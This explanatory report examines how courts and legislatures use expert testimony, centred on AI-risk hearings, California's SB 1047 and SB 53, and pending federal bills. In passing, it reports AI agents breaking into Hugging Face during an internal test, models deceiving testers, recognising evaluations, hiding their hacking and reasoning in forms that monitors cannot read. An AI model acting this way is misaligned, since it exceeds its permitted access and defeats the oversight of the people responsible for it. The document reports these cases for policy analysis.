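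Under Cheng's rule, a court could tell jurors to accept that AI systems sometimes deceive people in tests and that nobody has a fully reliable way to control them. It could not tell jurors to accept that the chance of extinction is 5 percent, because that figure is the median of one survey, and neither the people who say 20 percent nor those who say 0.1 percent would accept it as the position of their field. The jurors would have to choose between the schools of thought themselves. If the judge instead followed Caudill and colleagues and applied the Daubert test, the jurors might not hear any of these estimates.

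## How legislatures choose and use expert witnesses

Lawmakers can hear estimates that a judge would exclude, but only from witnesses a committee invites. The committee can leave an expert out without giving a reason.

### A congressional hearing, step by step

A committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, chooses a hearing's topic and has the final say over most of the witnesses. Staff look for candidates and often interview them first. According to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, Senate committees generally try to hear a range of views but may invite only people who agree with each other.

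Since 1971, a House rule has let minority-party members of a committee insist on at least one day of testimony from witnesses they choose, and the Senate has a similar rule. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) explains that minority members rarely invoke the House rule, because the majority usually agrees to invite a witness they want. If they invoke it, the chair still sets the date and can add another day for the majority's witnesses.

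The two parties need not have equal numbers of witnesses. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* (2025) lists four witnesses at a House hearing on AI regulation in May 2025. They came from a free-market think tank, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a venture capital firm and the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the technology industry. Only the AI Now witness was there for the Democrats. This three-to-one split reflected which party controlled the House and is not evidence of how AI researchers divide.

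Witnesses submit a written statement and summarise it at the hearing. House committees must post the statement online, at least a day ahead where practicable. Committees seldom limit its length, so experts can include studies and caveats they have no time to mention aloud.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), a House witness who does not represent a government must also disclose federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing's subject and date from the past three years. The witness must list any post as a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. The rule would have exposed few of the professors the tobacco industry paid, because it covers money from governments and not from companies. A computer scientist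 whose laboratory depends on an AI company's grants would not have to disclose them. Witnesses also judge for themselves which payments relate to the hearing, a weakness that *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, by the watchdog group POGO, describes in an earlier version of the rule.

Members then take turns asking questions, usually for five minutes each. With four witnesses on a panel, that leaves a member 75 seconds per witness, including the answers. An expert who has no good answer can keep talking until the time runs out, which would not work in court against a lawyer with hours to cross-examine. House committees can extend the questioning to an hour or have their staff do it, and members can send further questions in writing.

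Most Senate committees rarely put witnesses under oath when considering legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service, but do so more often in investigations. A deliberate lie to Congress can be a crime even without an oath. Committees can subpoena a witness who refuses to come, but they seldom need to because most people welcome the publicity.

### The British call for evidence

A select committee of the British House of Commons, a cross-party group of members who are not ministers, starts more openly, by publishing a "call for evidence" with its main questions. People with some expertise can answer in writing, according to House of Commons guidance. The committee then chooses some people to question in person. An inquiry may last several months and end in a report, or consist of a single day's testimony, according to the House of Commons' *Guide for witnesses giving written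 or oral evidence*.

A scientist unknown to the committee's staff can get her study in front of the committee by writing in. But the members still decide who speaks, and the people who write in are not a representative sample of their field, since companies with full-time policy departments can more easily find the time.

American committees could also collect evidence from the public. Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee that its earlier recommendation to study a platform for collecting public comment and evidence was a good place to start. She also said that committee staffs are roughly 40 percent smaller than they once were, so it is unclear who would read the submissions.

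### Who testifies, and why

Expert testimony can inform lawmakers, create a public record that an agency or court may consult years later, or lend credibility to a position the chair already holds. A single hearing often does all three, though the chair has no reason to admit to the third.

Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, looked for signs of these motives in the most complete record of congressional witnesses so far, which covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings from 1960 to 2018. They sorted the witnesses by employer and found that 25 percent were federal officials, about 9 percent worked for corporations, and about 8 percent worked for universities or think tanks. The number of witnesses has fallen to around a fifth of its late-1970s peak.

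The researchers then compared House hearings on a specific bill with hearings held without one. When there was no bill, committees invited relatively more academics, think tank staff and federal officials. Once there was a bill, they shifted towards unions, trade associations and membership groups, which can tell legislators who will support it. This suggests that committees want analysis mainly while they are still making up their minds, although witness lists are only indirect evidence of a chair's motives. A scientist who hopes to influence a law probably has a better chance of doing so by testifying before anyone has drafted it.

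Party politics also affects who is invited. When the president's party did not control the House, federal officials' share of witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points and researchers' share rose by 2 points. So committees sometimes hear from more researchers because they would rather not hear from the other party's administration.

To compare what witnesses contribute, the researchers counted words associated with analysis in House transcripts. Among witnesses, federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious groups the lowest. In a testimony of average length (1,923 words), officials used about 32 more of them than private citizens did. The measure is crude, since a witness can use analytical words and still be wrong.

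*Scientists in Congress*, a 2026 conference paper by Ban, Park and You, found that in hearings from 1997 to 2018, members made more political speeches when they were supposed to be questioning researchers than when they were questioning other witnesses. Members of both parties did this, especially on polarised issues, but Republicans did it more than Democrats.

AI hearings have drawn heavily on industry witnesses. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined industry influence in six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Eight of the 21 people who testified (38 percent) were technology executives, according to the subcommittee's witness lists. That is about four times the usual corporate share, though six hearings by one subcommittee are a small sample. Committees have good reason to invite executives, who know things about their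 systems that outsiders don't, but less reason to invite them in place of people who could contradict them.

### Which science each party cites

Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), matched 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing documents to the scientific papers they cited. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science an average of 196 more times in the next two-year Congress. The gap between left-leaning and right-leaning think tanks was even wider.

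The parties also cite different papers. Only 5 or 6 percent of the papers were cited by both parties, compared with the 12 or 13 percent expected by chance. Most papers are cited only once, which rules out overlap, but even among papers that Congress cited at least twice, the overlap was 31 percent, compared with an expected 59 percent. Two think tank reports on the minimum wage, one from each side, cited 62 papers in total and had only one in common. The left-leaning report mostly cited research on who gains from a higher minimum wage, and the other cited research on who loses a job.

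Differences in trust may be part of the explanation. In a survey of about 3,500 political professionals, including congressional staff, officials and lobbyists, 96 percent of Democrats at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64 percent of Republicans.

The hearing documents include witnesses' own statements, so the citations partly reflect who testified and how they write, and a member may never have read any of the papers. The study's funders included Data for Progress, a progressive group, though this does not change the counts. The finding that each side cites its own literature is more worrying for AI, because a committee can cite a great deal of research and still hear only the evidence that suits it.

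### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own scientists at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 to study new technologies. A board divided equally between the parties oversaw the office. Committees, but not individual members, could request a report. OTA's staff also helped committees find experts and make sense of disagreements among them.

In 1983, OTA reviewed the research on polygraph tests, an earlier form of which had been rejected as evidence in *Frye*. It found some evidence that the tests worked in criminal investigations, but very little that they could screen job applicants. Five years later, Congress banned most private employers from using them for screening. The report was not the only reason for the ban, but it showed lawmakers that the test's reliability depended on how it was used, a distinction that two opposing witnesses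 might not have drawn.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was small, and Leary (1995) reported in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* that it was widely praised for its impartiality. Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 on a promise to shrink the government. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes a Senate Republican committee's argument that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties. OTA closed on September 29, 1995, according to Princeton University, which keeps its publications online.

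Ban and colleagues used OTA's closure to test what happens when lawmakers lose in-house advice. They compared the two House committees that had relied on OTA most, Science and Energy and Commerce, with the others. The share of those two committees' witnesses who came from universities and think tanks fell by at least 24 percent, even though losing OTA gave them more reason to invite outside scientists. This is probably because finding experts takes expertise, and Congress had cut committee staff at the same time. The size of the drop is uncertain because the affected group had only two committees and a new majority changed much else that year.

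Congress has since rebuilt some of this capacity inside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditor. Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, reports that GAO produced 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019. GAO opened a science office in 2019 and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. That office has since assessed generative AI. Congress can also commission studies from the National Academies. Both bodies can review the evidence on AI without taking a side, but a committee chair who has already made up their mind is free to ignore the findings.

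### How courts review a legislature's facts

When someone challenges a law, a judge may have to review the legislative facts behind it. For most economic regulation, this review is very light. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court wrote that such a law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Courts expect much more evidence when a law restricts speech, and the amount depends on whether the law targets what people say.

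*Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* concerned a 1992 law that made cable companies carry local broadcast stations. Congress feared that the companies would otherwise drop many of these stations, and that households without cable would lose free television. Choosing which channels to carry is a form of speech, but the law did not favour any message, so the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which required the law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

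In 1994 the justices sent the case back for more evidence that the stations were in danger. Three years later they upheld the law by five votes to four. Experts still disagreed about how many stations would suffer, but Congress had held three years of hearings. The majority asked only whether Congress had drawn "reasonable inferences based on substantial evidence", not whether it was right.

The Supreme Court did not defer to California in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which concerned the state's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Because the ban depended on the games' content, the Court applied strict scrutiny, which required the state to prove that the games caused real harm and that the ban was necessary to prevent it.

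California relied on research by the psychologist Craig Anderson and others. In one study, people who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Anderson had conceded that the effects of such games were about as large as those of Bugs Bunny cartoons. The state cited *Turner* and argued that its legislature could choose between competing studies. Justice Scalia answered that because California "bears the risk of uncertainty, ambiguous proof will not suffice".

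He also dismissed nearly all the research as mere correlation. This was too harsh, because some of the studies were randomised experiments, which can show causation. Their real weakness was that filling in a missing letter, or blasting an opponent with a louder noise, is very different from hurting someone. A court could raise the same objection to laboratory studies of misbehaving AI.

Justice Breyer dissented, and no other justice joined his opinion. He admitted that he lacked the expertise to say which researchers were right, but noted that professional associations of paediatricians and psychologists had reviewed the studies and found a significant risk. He would have deferred to the legislature on that basis. His approach is close to the deference to scientific communities that Cheng recommends.

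Courts do not always accept a legislature's factual findings, even when they uphold the law. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on an abortion procedure and said that legislatures have wide discretion where medicine is uncertain. But it refused to rely on Congress's finding that no medical school taught the procedure, because some did.

### An AI law challenged as a restriction on speech

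Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In the Florida lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, the judge wrote in May 2025 that she was not prepared at that stage to hold that it is. An AI company challenging a statute would argue that it is, and the strength of that argument would depend on what the statute regulated.

A law requiring developers to test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and to keep it from being stolen, would regulate what companies do regardless of the model's output. A judge would therefore probably apply the lenient test from *Beach*, or at most the one from *Turner*, and under either test lawmakers could rely on contested forecasts. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American users. The justices accepted Congress's prediction that China might exploit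 Americans' data, even if it had not yet done so. They quoted *Turner* for the point that legislators must often act when "complete empirical support may be unavailable".

A law that bars chatbots from discussing certain subjects with teenagers, or from generating misleading political videos, is much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. If a court treats the output as speech, *Brown* applies because the law restricts that speech based on its content. The state would then need good evidence that this kind of output causes the harm, and would lose most of its usual freedom to act on an unproven danger.

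Disclosure laws can also face First Amendment challenges. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children, because the law forced them to give opinions on a disputed question. A law that made AI developers publish their views on catastrophic risk would invite the same challenge, but requiring them to publish test results would be easier to defend because those are facts.

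Lawmakers who expect a court challenge can prepare for it at the hearing by asking scientists how the harm occurs, inviting the best critic of their studies, and putting the papers in the printed record. That may be enough under *Turner*, but under *Brown* the state may have to prove its case again with experts who can meet the rules of evidence. A scientist who spoke to a committee for five minutes, without an oath, might have to defend the same claims before a judge who can exclude them. Minnesota faced this risk when it defended its deepfake law with a declaration from Jeff Hancock that contained invented citations.

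## AI risk testimony before lawmakers, 2023 to 2026

American lawmakers began hearing regularly about catastrophic AI risk in the spring of 2023, often from the same dozen or so people. Congress has not yet passed a law on it. California passed one in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stronger version. The debate over those two bills is the best-documented case so far of a legislature dealing with experts who disagree about AI.

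### Three Senate hearings

On May 16, 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the industry. Altman asked Congress to create an agency to grant and revoke licences for the most capable AI systems. Marcus wanted a safety review before release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives new drugs. Montgomery asked Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

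Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell appeared before the same subcommittee that July. Amodei said that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out a biological attack, and he asked for mandatory testing of new models and tighter control of advanced chips. Bengio wanted international cooperation and research into defences. Russell proposed a regulator and a rule to shut down any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. Congress had not passed such a rule by the time OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three years later.

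Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democrat and Republican who led the subcommittee, published a plan in September 2023 that included a licensing body, but Congress never enacted it. President Biden issued an order that October requiring developers to report safety tests on very large models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Altman had changed his mind by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that making companies get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous".

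In September 2024 the subcommittee heard from four former insiders: Helen Toner and William Saunders, both formerly of OpenAI, Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Saunders said that security at OpenAI was at times so weak that he or hundreds of other employees could have stolen its best models. He asked for outside testing and a safe way for employees to warn the government. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025.

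### The fight over SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and follow it, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2026, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would also have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

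The two thresholds were roughly equivalent at the time. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10^26 operations takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million. Probably no model on the market had taken that much computation to train when Wiener introduced the bill.

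Eminent scientists disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a letter calling it a bare minimum, and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies also supported it. Yann LeCun opposed it, as did Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's deep learning team, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose image database helped start the modern AI boom. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic criticised an early draft, obtained several changes, and then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

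Critics said that computing power was a poor measure of danger, because a small model trained on genetic data might help a bioterrorist more than a huge chatbot would. Supporters answered that general abilities had risen steadily with computing power, and that the threshold spared start-ups and universities. Events have since favoured the critics somewhat. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones but took only about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, a thirtieth of the threshold.

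Li worried most about open models, whose developers publish the files so that anyone can run or alter a copy. She feared that companies would stop publishing models that university researchers rely on, because no developer can shut down a copy on a stranger's computer. Wiener narrowed the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, and made anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result. The original developer could still be held responsible for modifications that cost less, and stripping the safeguards from an open model can cost very little. Supporters thought this was right, since a company should perhaps not publish a model that is so easily made dangerous.

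Ng compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender or a guided bomb, and said lawmakers should regulate applications. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful version of this argument in a 2024 essay. They argued that a model writing a persuasive e-mail has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so testing the model alone will not show whether it is safe. The argument is good for fraud but much weaker for a model that misbehaves before it has any customers. For example, a law limited to applications might well not have covered the internal test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

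"Reasonable care" also had no settled test. Eight California Democrats in Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote that the bill relied on standards federal scientists had not finished developing, and that it neglected present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. Supporters could reply that sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to do much of the same testing voluntarily.

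### The veto and SB 53

Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model would be used in a risky setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

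His objection about smaller models was an odd reason for a veto, since it is an argument for a broader law. A year later he signed a bill with the same computing threshold. Industry lobbying may have mattered more than the veto message suggests.

Newsom asked Li, one of the bill's best-known opponents, to help lead an expert working group that would advise on what should replace the bill. Her co-leaders were Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist and dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court.

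The group published its report in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill. It wrote that policy should rest on evidence, including careful prediction as well as harms already observed, and gave the example that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. It cited the tobacco industry as a warning about companies that withhold what they know, and noted that evidence that AI could contribute to biological and other weapons had grown since the veto. It did not endorse the most extreme forecasts, but wrote that the consequences of doing nothing would be very serious if they were right.

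Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

| Proposal | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Working group | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Recommended more disclosure | Required of large developers |
| Reporting of incidents | Within 72 hours | Recommended | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
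| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Recommended | Yes |
| Outside assessment | Yearly audit | Recommended | Not required, but developers must disclose their use of outside assessors |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | No recommendation | Not required |
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Yes | No recommendation | No |
| Which developers | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Warned against relying on computing power alone | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |

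The provisions that survived in SB 53 mostly require disclosure. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own safety plan, but not for writing a weak one. The experts who feared catastrophe persuaded the state to define it, but not to make developers liable for failing to prevent it. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

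The reporting duty in SB 53 is narrow. A loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. A separate provision covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A company could argue that the Hugging Face breach, a break-in at another firm, met neither condition.

### A private briefing and a hearing on "rogue AI"

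In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon's post when he invited colleagues to a private, bipartisan briefing on September 16. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reported that the speakers would be Hinton; Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach; and Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

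Bernie Sanders's private Senate briefing on AI dangers has no public transcript, so the guest list is the best evidence of what senators heard. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). The speakers also didn't include anyone like LeCun, who could have argued the danger was small. Afterwards, Tegmark said lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously and called for an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). Marcus had asked for much the same thing in 2023.

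A week after the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning artificial superintelligence and creating a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Sanders probably did not get the idea from the briefing, because he had already introduced a bill to pause AI development.

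On September 30 Hawley held a public hearing in a different subcommittee, titled "Rogue AI". He said that Altman had declined to come. OpenAI said that it had received the invitation only five days before the hearing and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Both statements can be true, but the five witnesses at the hearing testified under oath and on the public record, which does not happen in private meetings.

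One witness was Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs a small research group, the AI Futures Project. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he gave about a 50 percent chance that AI companies will have automated the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. Staff would then rely on explanations written by AI systems to understand what other AI systems were doing.

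Kokotajlo gave three reasons to think that companies will get worse at noticing when a model pursues goals of its own. Models increasingly recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Researchers are also losing the ability to follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes as it works, and models are becoming good enough at hacking to hide what they have done. He pointed out that the agents behind the July breach had apparently scored reasonably well on tests of whether they would behave as intended.

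All three claims are about things that researchers can measure now. The 50 percent estimate is a personal guess, as Kokotajlo said himself, and a judge would probably exclude it from a trial. But its date is only two years away, so senators will soon learn whether the event happened.

He asked the government to give outsiders far more access to AI companies, since METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents and had only six days on OpenAI's premises. He also asked it to push companies to use less of their computing power for AI research, perhaps 10 percent instead of about half. That would be a large cut at first, but if a company's total computing power triples every year, a 10 percent share will equal today's 50 percent after about a year and a half, when the total has grown about fivefold. A lasting limit would have to cap the amount of computing power used for AI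 research as well as the share.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified that existing law on negligence and defective products might cover an accident. Criminal hacking laws, he said, usually require proof of intent, a requirement that is hard to apply when no person chose the target. Liu reported that Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability when an AI agent kills or injures someone or damages critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a victim has to prove only that the system caused the harm, not that the company was careless.

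Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, recommended placing independent evaluators inside companies while they develop their models. Senator Ruben Gallego asked him how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could not interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and he said there was no reliable way to monitor such reasoning.

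### New York asks for a number

The New York City Council held a hearing on October 5 to consider ten AI bills. It lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Coxon came voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified remotely under subpoena.

Coxon told the council that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs". *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Turner puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". News accounts of the hearing describe no method behind either figure. A council member should also consider how these witnesses came to testify. If 5 researchers out of 100 think catastrophe is likely, and those 5 are the most likely to resign in protest, a hearing with former employees will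 make the field look much more worried than a random sample would. The witnesses' accounts of what they saw at work are more valuable than their probability estimates. Coxon, for example, described workplaces where AI produces most of the code and employees have stopped reviewing it closely.

Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify the worst-case risk, but none of the companies gave odds. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she did not know whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent and did not think it mattered. "None of these levels is remotely acceptable," she said, according to Izaguirre (2026), in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

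That was a little unfair. Dwyer's reasoning is close to that of Russell, who argued in his deposition that the risk was unacceptable anywhere in the range experts give. But the probability matters a good deal when lawmakers choose among precautions. If a precaution would eliminate the risk but cause a loss 0.1 percent as large as the one it prevents, it is worth taking whether the chance is 1 or 20 percent. If it would cause a loss 10 percent as large, as a long halt to AI development conceivably might, it is worth taking at 20 percent but not at 1.

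Dwyer may also have been cautious for legal reasons, since a nonprofit had sued OpenAI over the breach six days earlier and a company's statements are admissible against it. She told the council under oath that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that they can keep those models under human control. Legally, that answer was not much safer than a number would have been, because a plaintiff could quote it and ask to see OpenAI's case.

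SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ignored a subpoena and missed the hearing. It testified later in October, and Menin called its testimony "simply unacceptable", according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

### Witnesses who saw less danger, or a different one

LeCun told the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023 that AI systems were still far from human intelligence and that open research was the best way to make them safe. The first claim has become less convincing in some respects, now that AI agents do work that would take a skilled programmer a day. The second is still debated, because outsiders can inspect an open model and find its flaws, but nobody can withdraw the model once it is released.

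At the "Rogue AI" hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos said AI was making known attacks on power plants and waterworks faster and easier, not creating new ones. His example, as Liu reported, was from Monterrey, Mexico, where someone used AI to find the network that controls the city's water supply and then to try thousands of passwords in quick succession. The passwords failed because the utility had replaced the default ones. Congress could act on this kind of evidence without settling questions about superintelligence. Many small American utilities lack the staff to monitor their networks.

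Other witnesses think the focus on catastrophe distracts from harm that is already happening. *Testimony* (2026), a submission to a New York State Senate hearing that January, criticised recent state legislation for covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train and disasters that kill more than 100 people or do $1 billion of damage. It accepted that the state must regulate such disasters, but argued that smaller systems hurt people too. Mitchell had likewise asked senators in 2024 to pay more attention to how people would actually use AI. The disagreement is about priorities, not about whether catastrophe is possible. A legislature can pass laws on both kinds of harm, though its time and attention are limited.

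### The argument about China

Most of the Republicans at the hearing, and some Democrats, worried about slowing American companies while Chinese ones continued. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Senator Joni Ernst. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that the Chinese government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked in its economy.

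These senators disagree about quantities that none of them stated. Let *a* be the chance of disaster if American companies keep racing and stay ahead, *b* the chance if they slow down and still stay ahead, and *c* the chance if a Chinese developer takes the lead. If slowing down has a probability *q* of giving China the lead, it is safer than racing when

(1 − *q*) × *b* + *q* × *c* < *a*

If *a* is 10 percent, *b* is 4 percent and *c* is 20 percent, slowing down is safer as long as *q* is below 37.5 percent. Senator Rick Scott said that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life". If he thinks a Chinese lead would itself be the disaster, *c* is 100 percent, and slowing down is safer only if *q* is below about 6 percent. If Gallego is right that Beijing would keep its systems under control, *c* might be no higher than *a*, in which case slowing down is safer whatever *q*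 is.

Congress has heard some evidence on *q*. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2023 that people overestimate China's technological power because they look at its inventions and ignore how slowly these spread through its economy. In June 2026 the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned a House subcommittee that foreign developers could train their models on the outputs of American ones, copying the American models' abilities without their safeguards. He presented this as a threat, and I agree, but it also means that a slowdown in America would slow the companies that copy. The hearing was mainly about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, but the House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) also lists keeping America's lead in new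 technologies as an aim.

The argument is a strong objection to a law that binds only American developers and greatly delays them, but a weak one to incident reporting, whistleblower protections or outside testing, which take companies far less time.

### Bengio in Ottawa

Bengio, who teaches in Montreal, also testified in February 2024 to the Canadian House of Commons committee studying the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger government bill on privacy. He warned that AI might match human abilities within years or decades and urged members to pass a law quickly. Other witnesses complained that the bill left too much to later regulations and that the government had consulted too few people before writing it.

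The committee was still working through the bill when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, and the bill died. The reasons were mostly political, since Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had just announced his resignation. Canada still has no such law, even though the government at the time wanted to regulate AI and one of the world's most eminent AI scientists had asked it to hurry.

### What moved lawmakers

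Experts' scientific standing has led legislators to invite them to testify, but it has not been enough to get a law passed. Hinton, Bengio and Russell have warned legislators about AI risk since 2023, and in California equally distinguished scientists opposed them.

Coxon was little known before he resigned, yet Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported that he drew a broader reaction from lawmakers than earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff had. Some of the lawmakers who called for new rules seldom join debates about AI. Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that he is sincere, and unlike most professors, he had seen how the companies work. But Saunders, who had also resigned and gave a similar warning in testimony in 2024, had much less effect.

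The most obvious difference is that when Coxon spoke in 2026, lawmakers already knew of the breach, which had drawn attention on its own, and his warning helped to explain it. In late July, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman was due to meet Senator Mark Warner that week. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) describes separate demands for information from Democratic and Republican senators.

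This comparison rests on only two cases, and other things had changed by 2026. AI systems were far more capable, Coxon's posts spread quickly on social media, and OpenAI itself asked for mandatory national safety rules that same week. Still, the pattern resembles tobacco in 1994, when leaked internal documents made lawmakers and the public pay attention to a danger that scientists had described for decades.

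Numerical forecasts seem to have mattered least. SB 53 applies to a "foreseeable and material risk" of catastrophe and gives no percentage. Short-range forecasts of what AI will be able to do have a better record than estimates of the odds of extinction, and lawmakers might use them more. Meserole (2026) told the House subcommittee in June that one earlier forecast had been "largely on point" (*Meserole CIP AI Security Landscape Testimony*).

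### The federal bills pending in December 2026

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals on the most advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up AI model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, and let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow.

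Nearly everything in the three proposals resembles something a witness requested. Schiff's approval requirement is close to one that Altman and Marcus proposed in 2023, though Altman later rejected the idea. Hobbhahn asked for evaluators inside companies, Ohm for liability, and Kokotajlo for a slower pace. But these similarities are weak evidence that testimony influenced the proposals, because the ideas had circulated for years and the same groups advise both witnesses and congressional staff. Nothing in the public record directly links any of the proposals to a particular witness's testimony.

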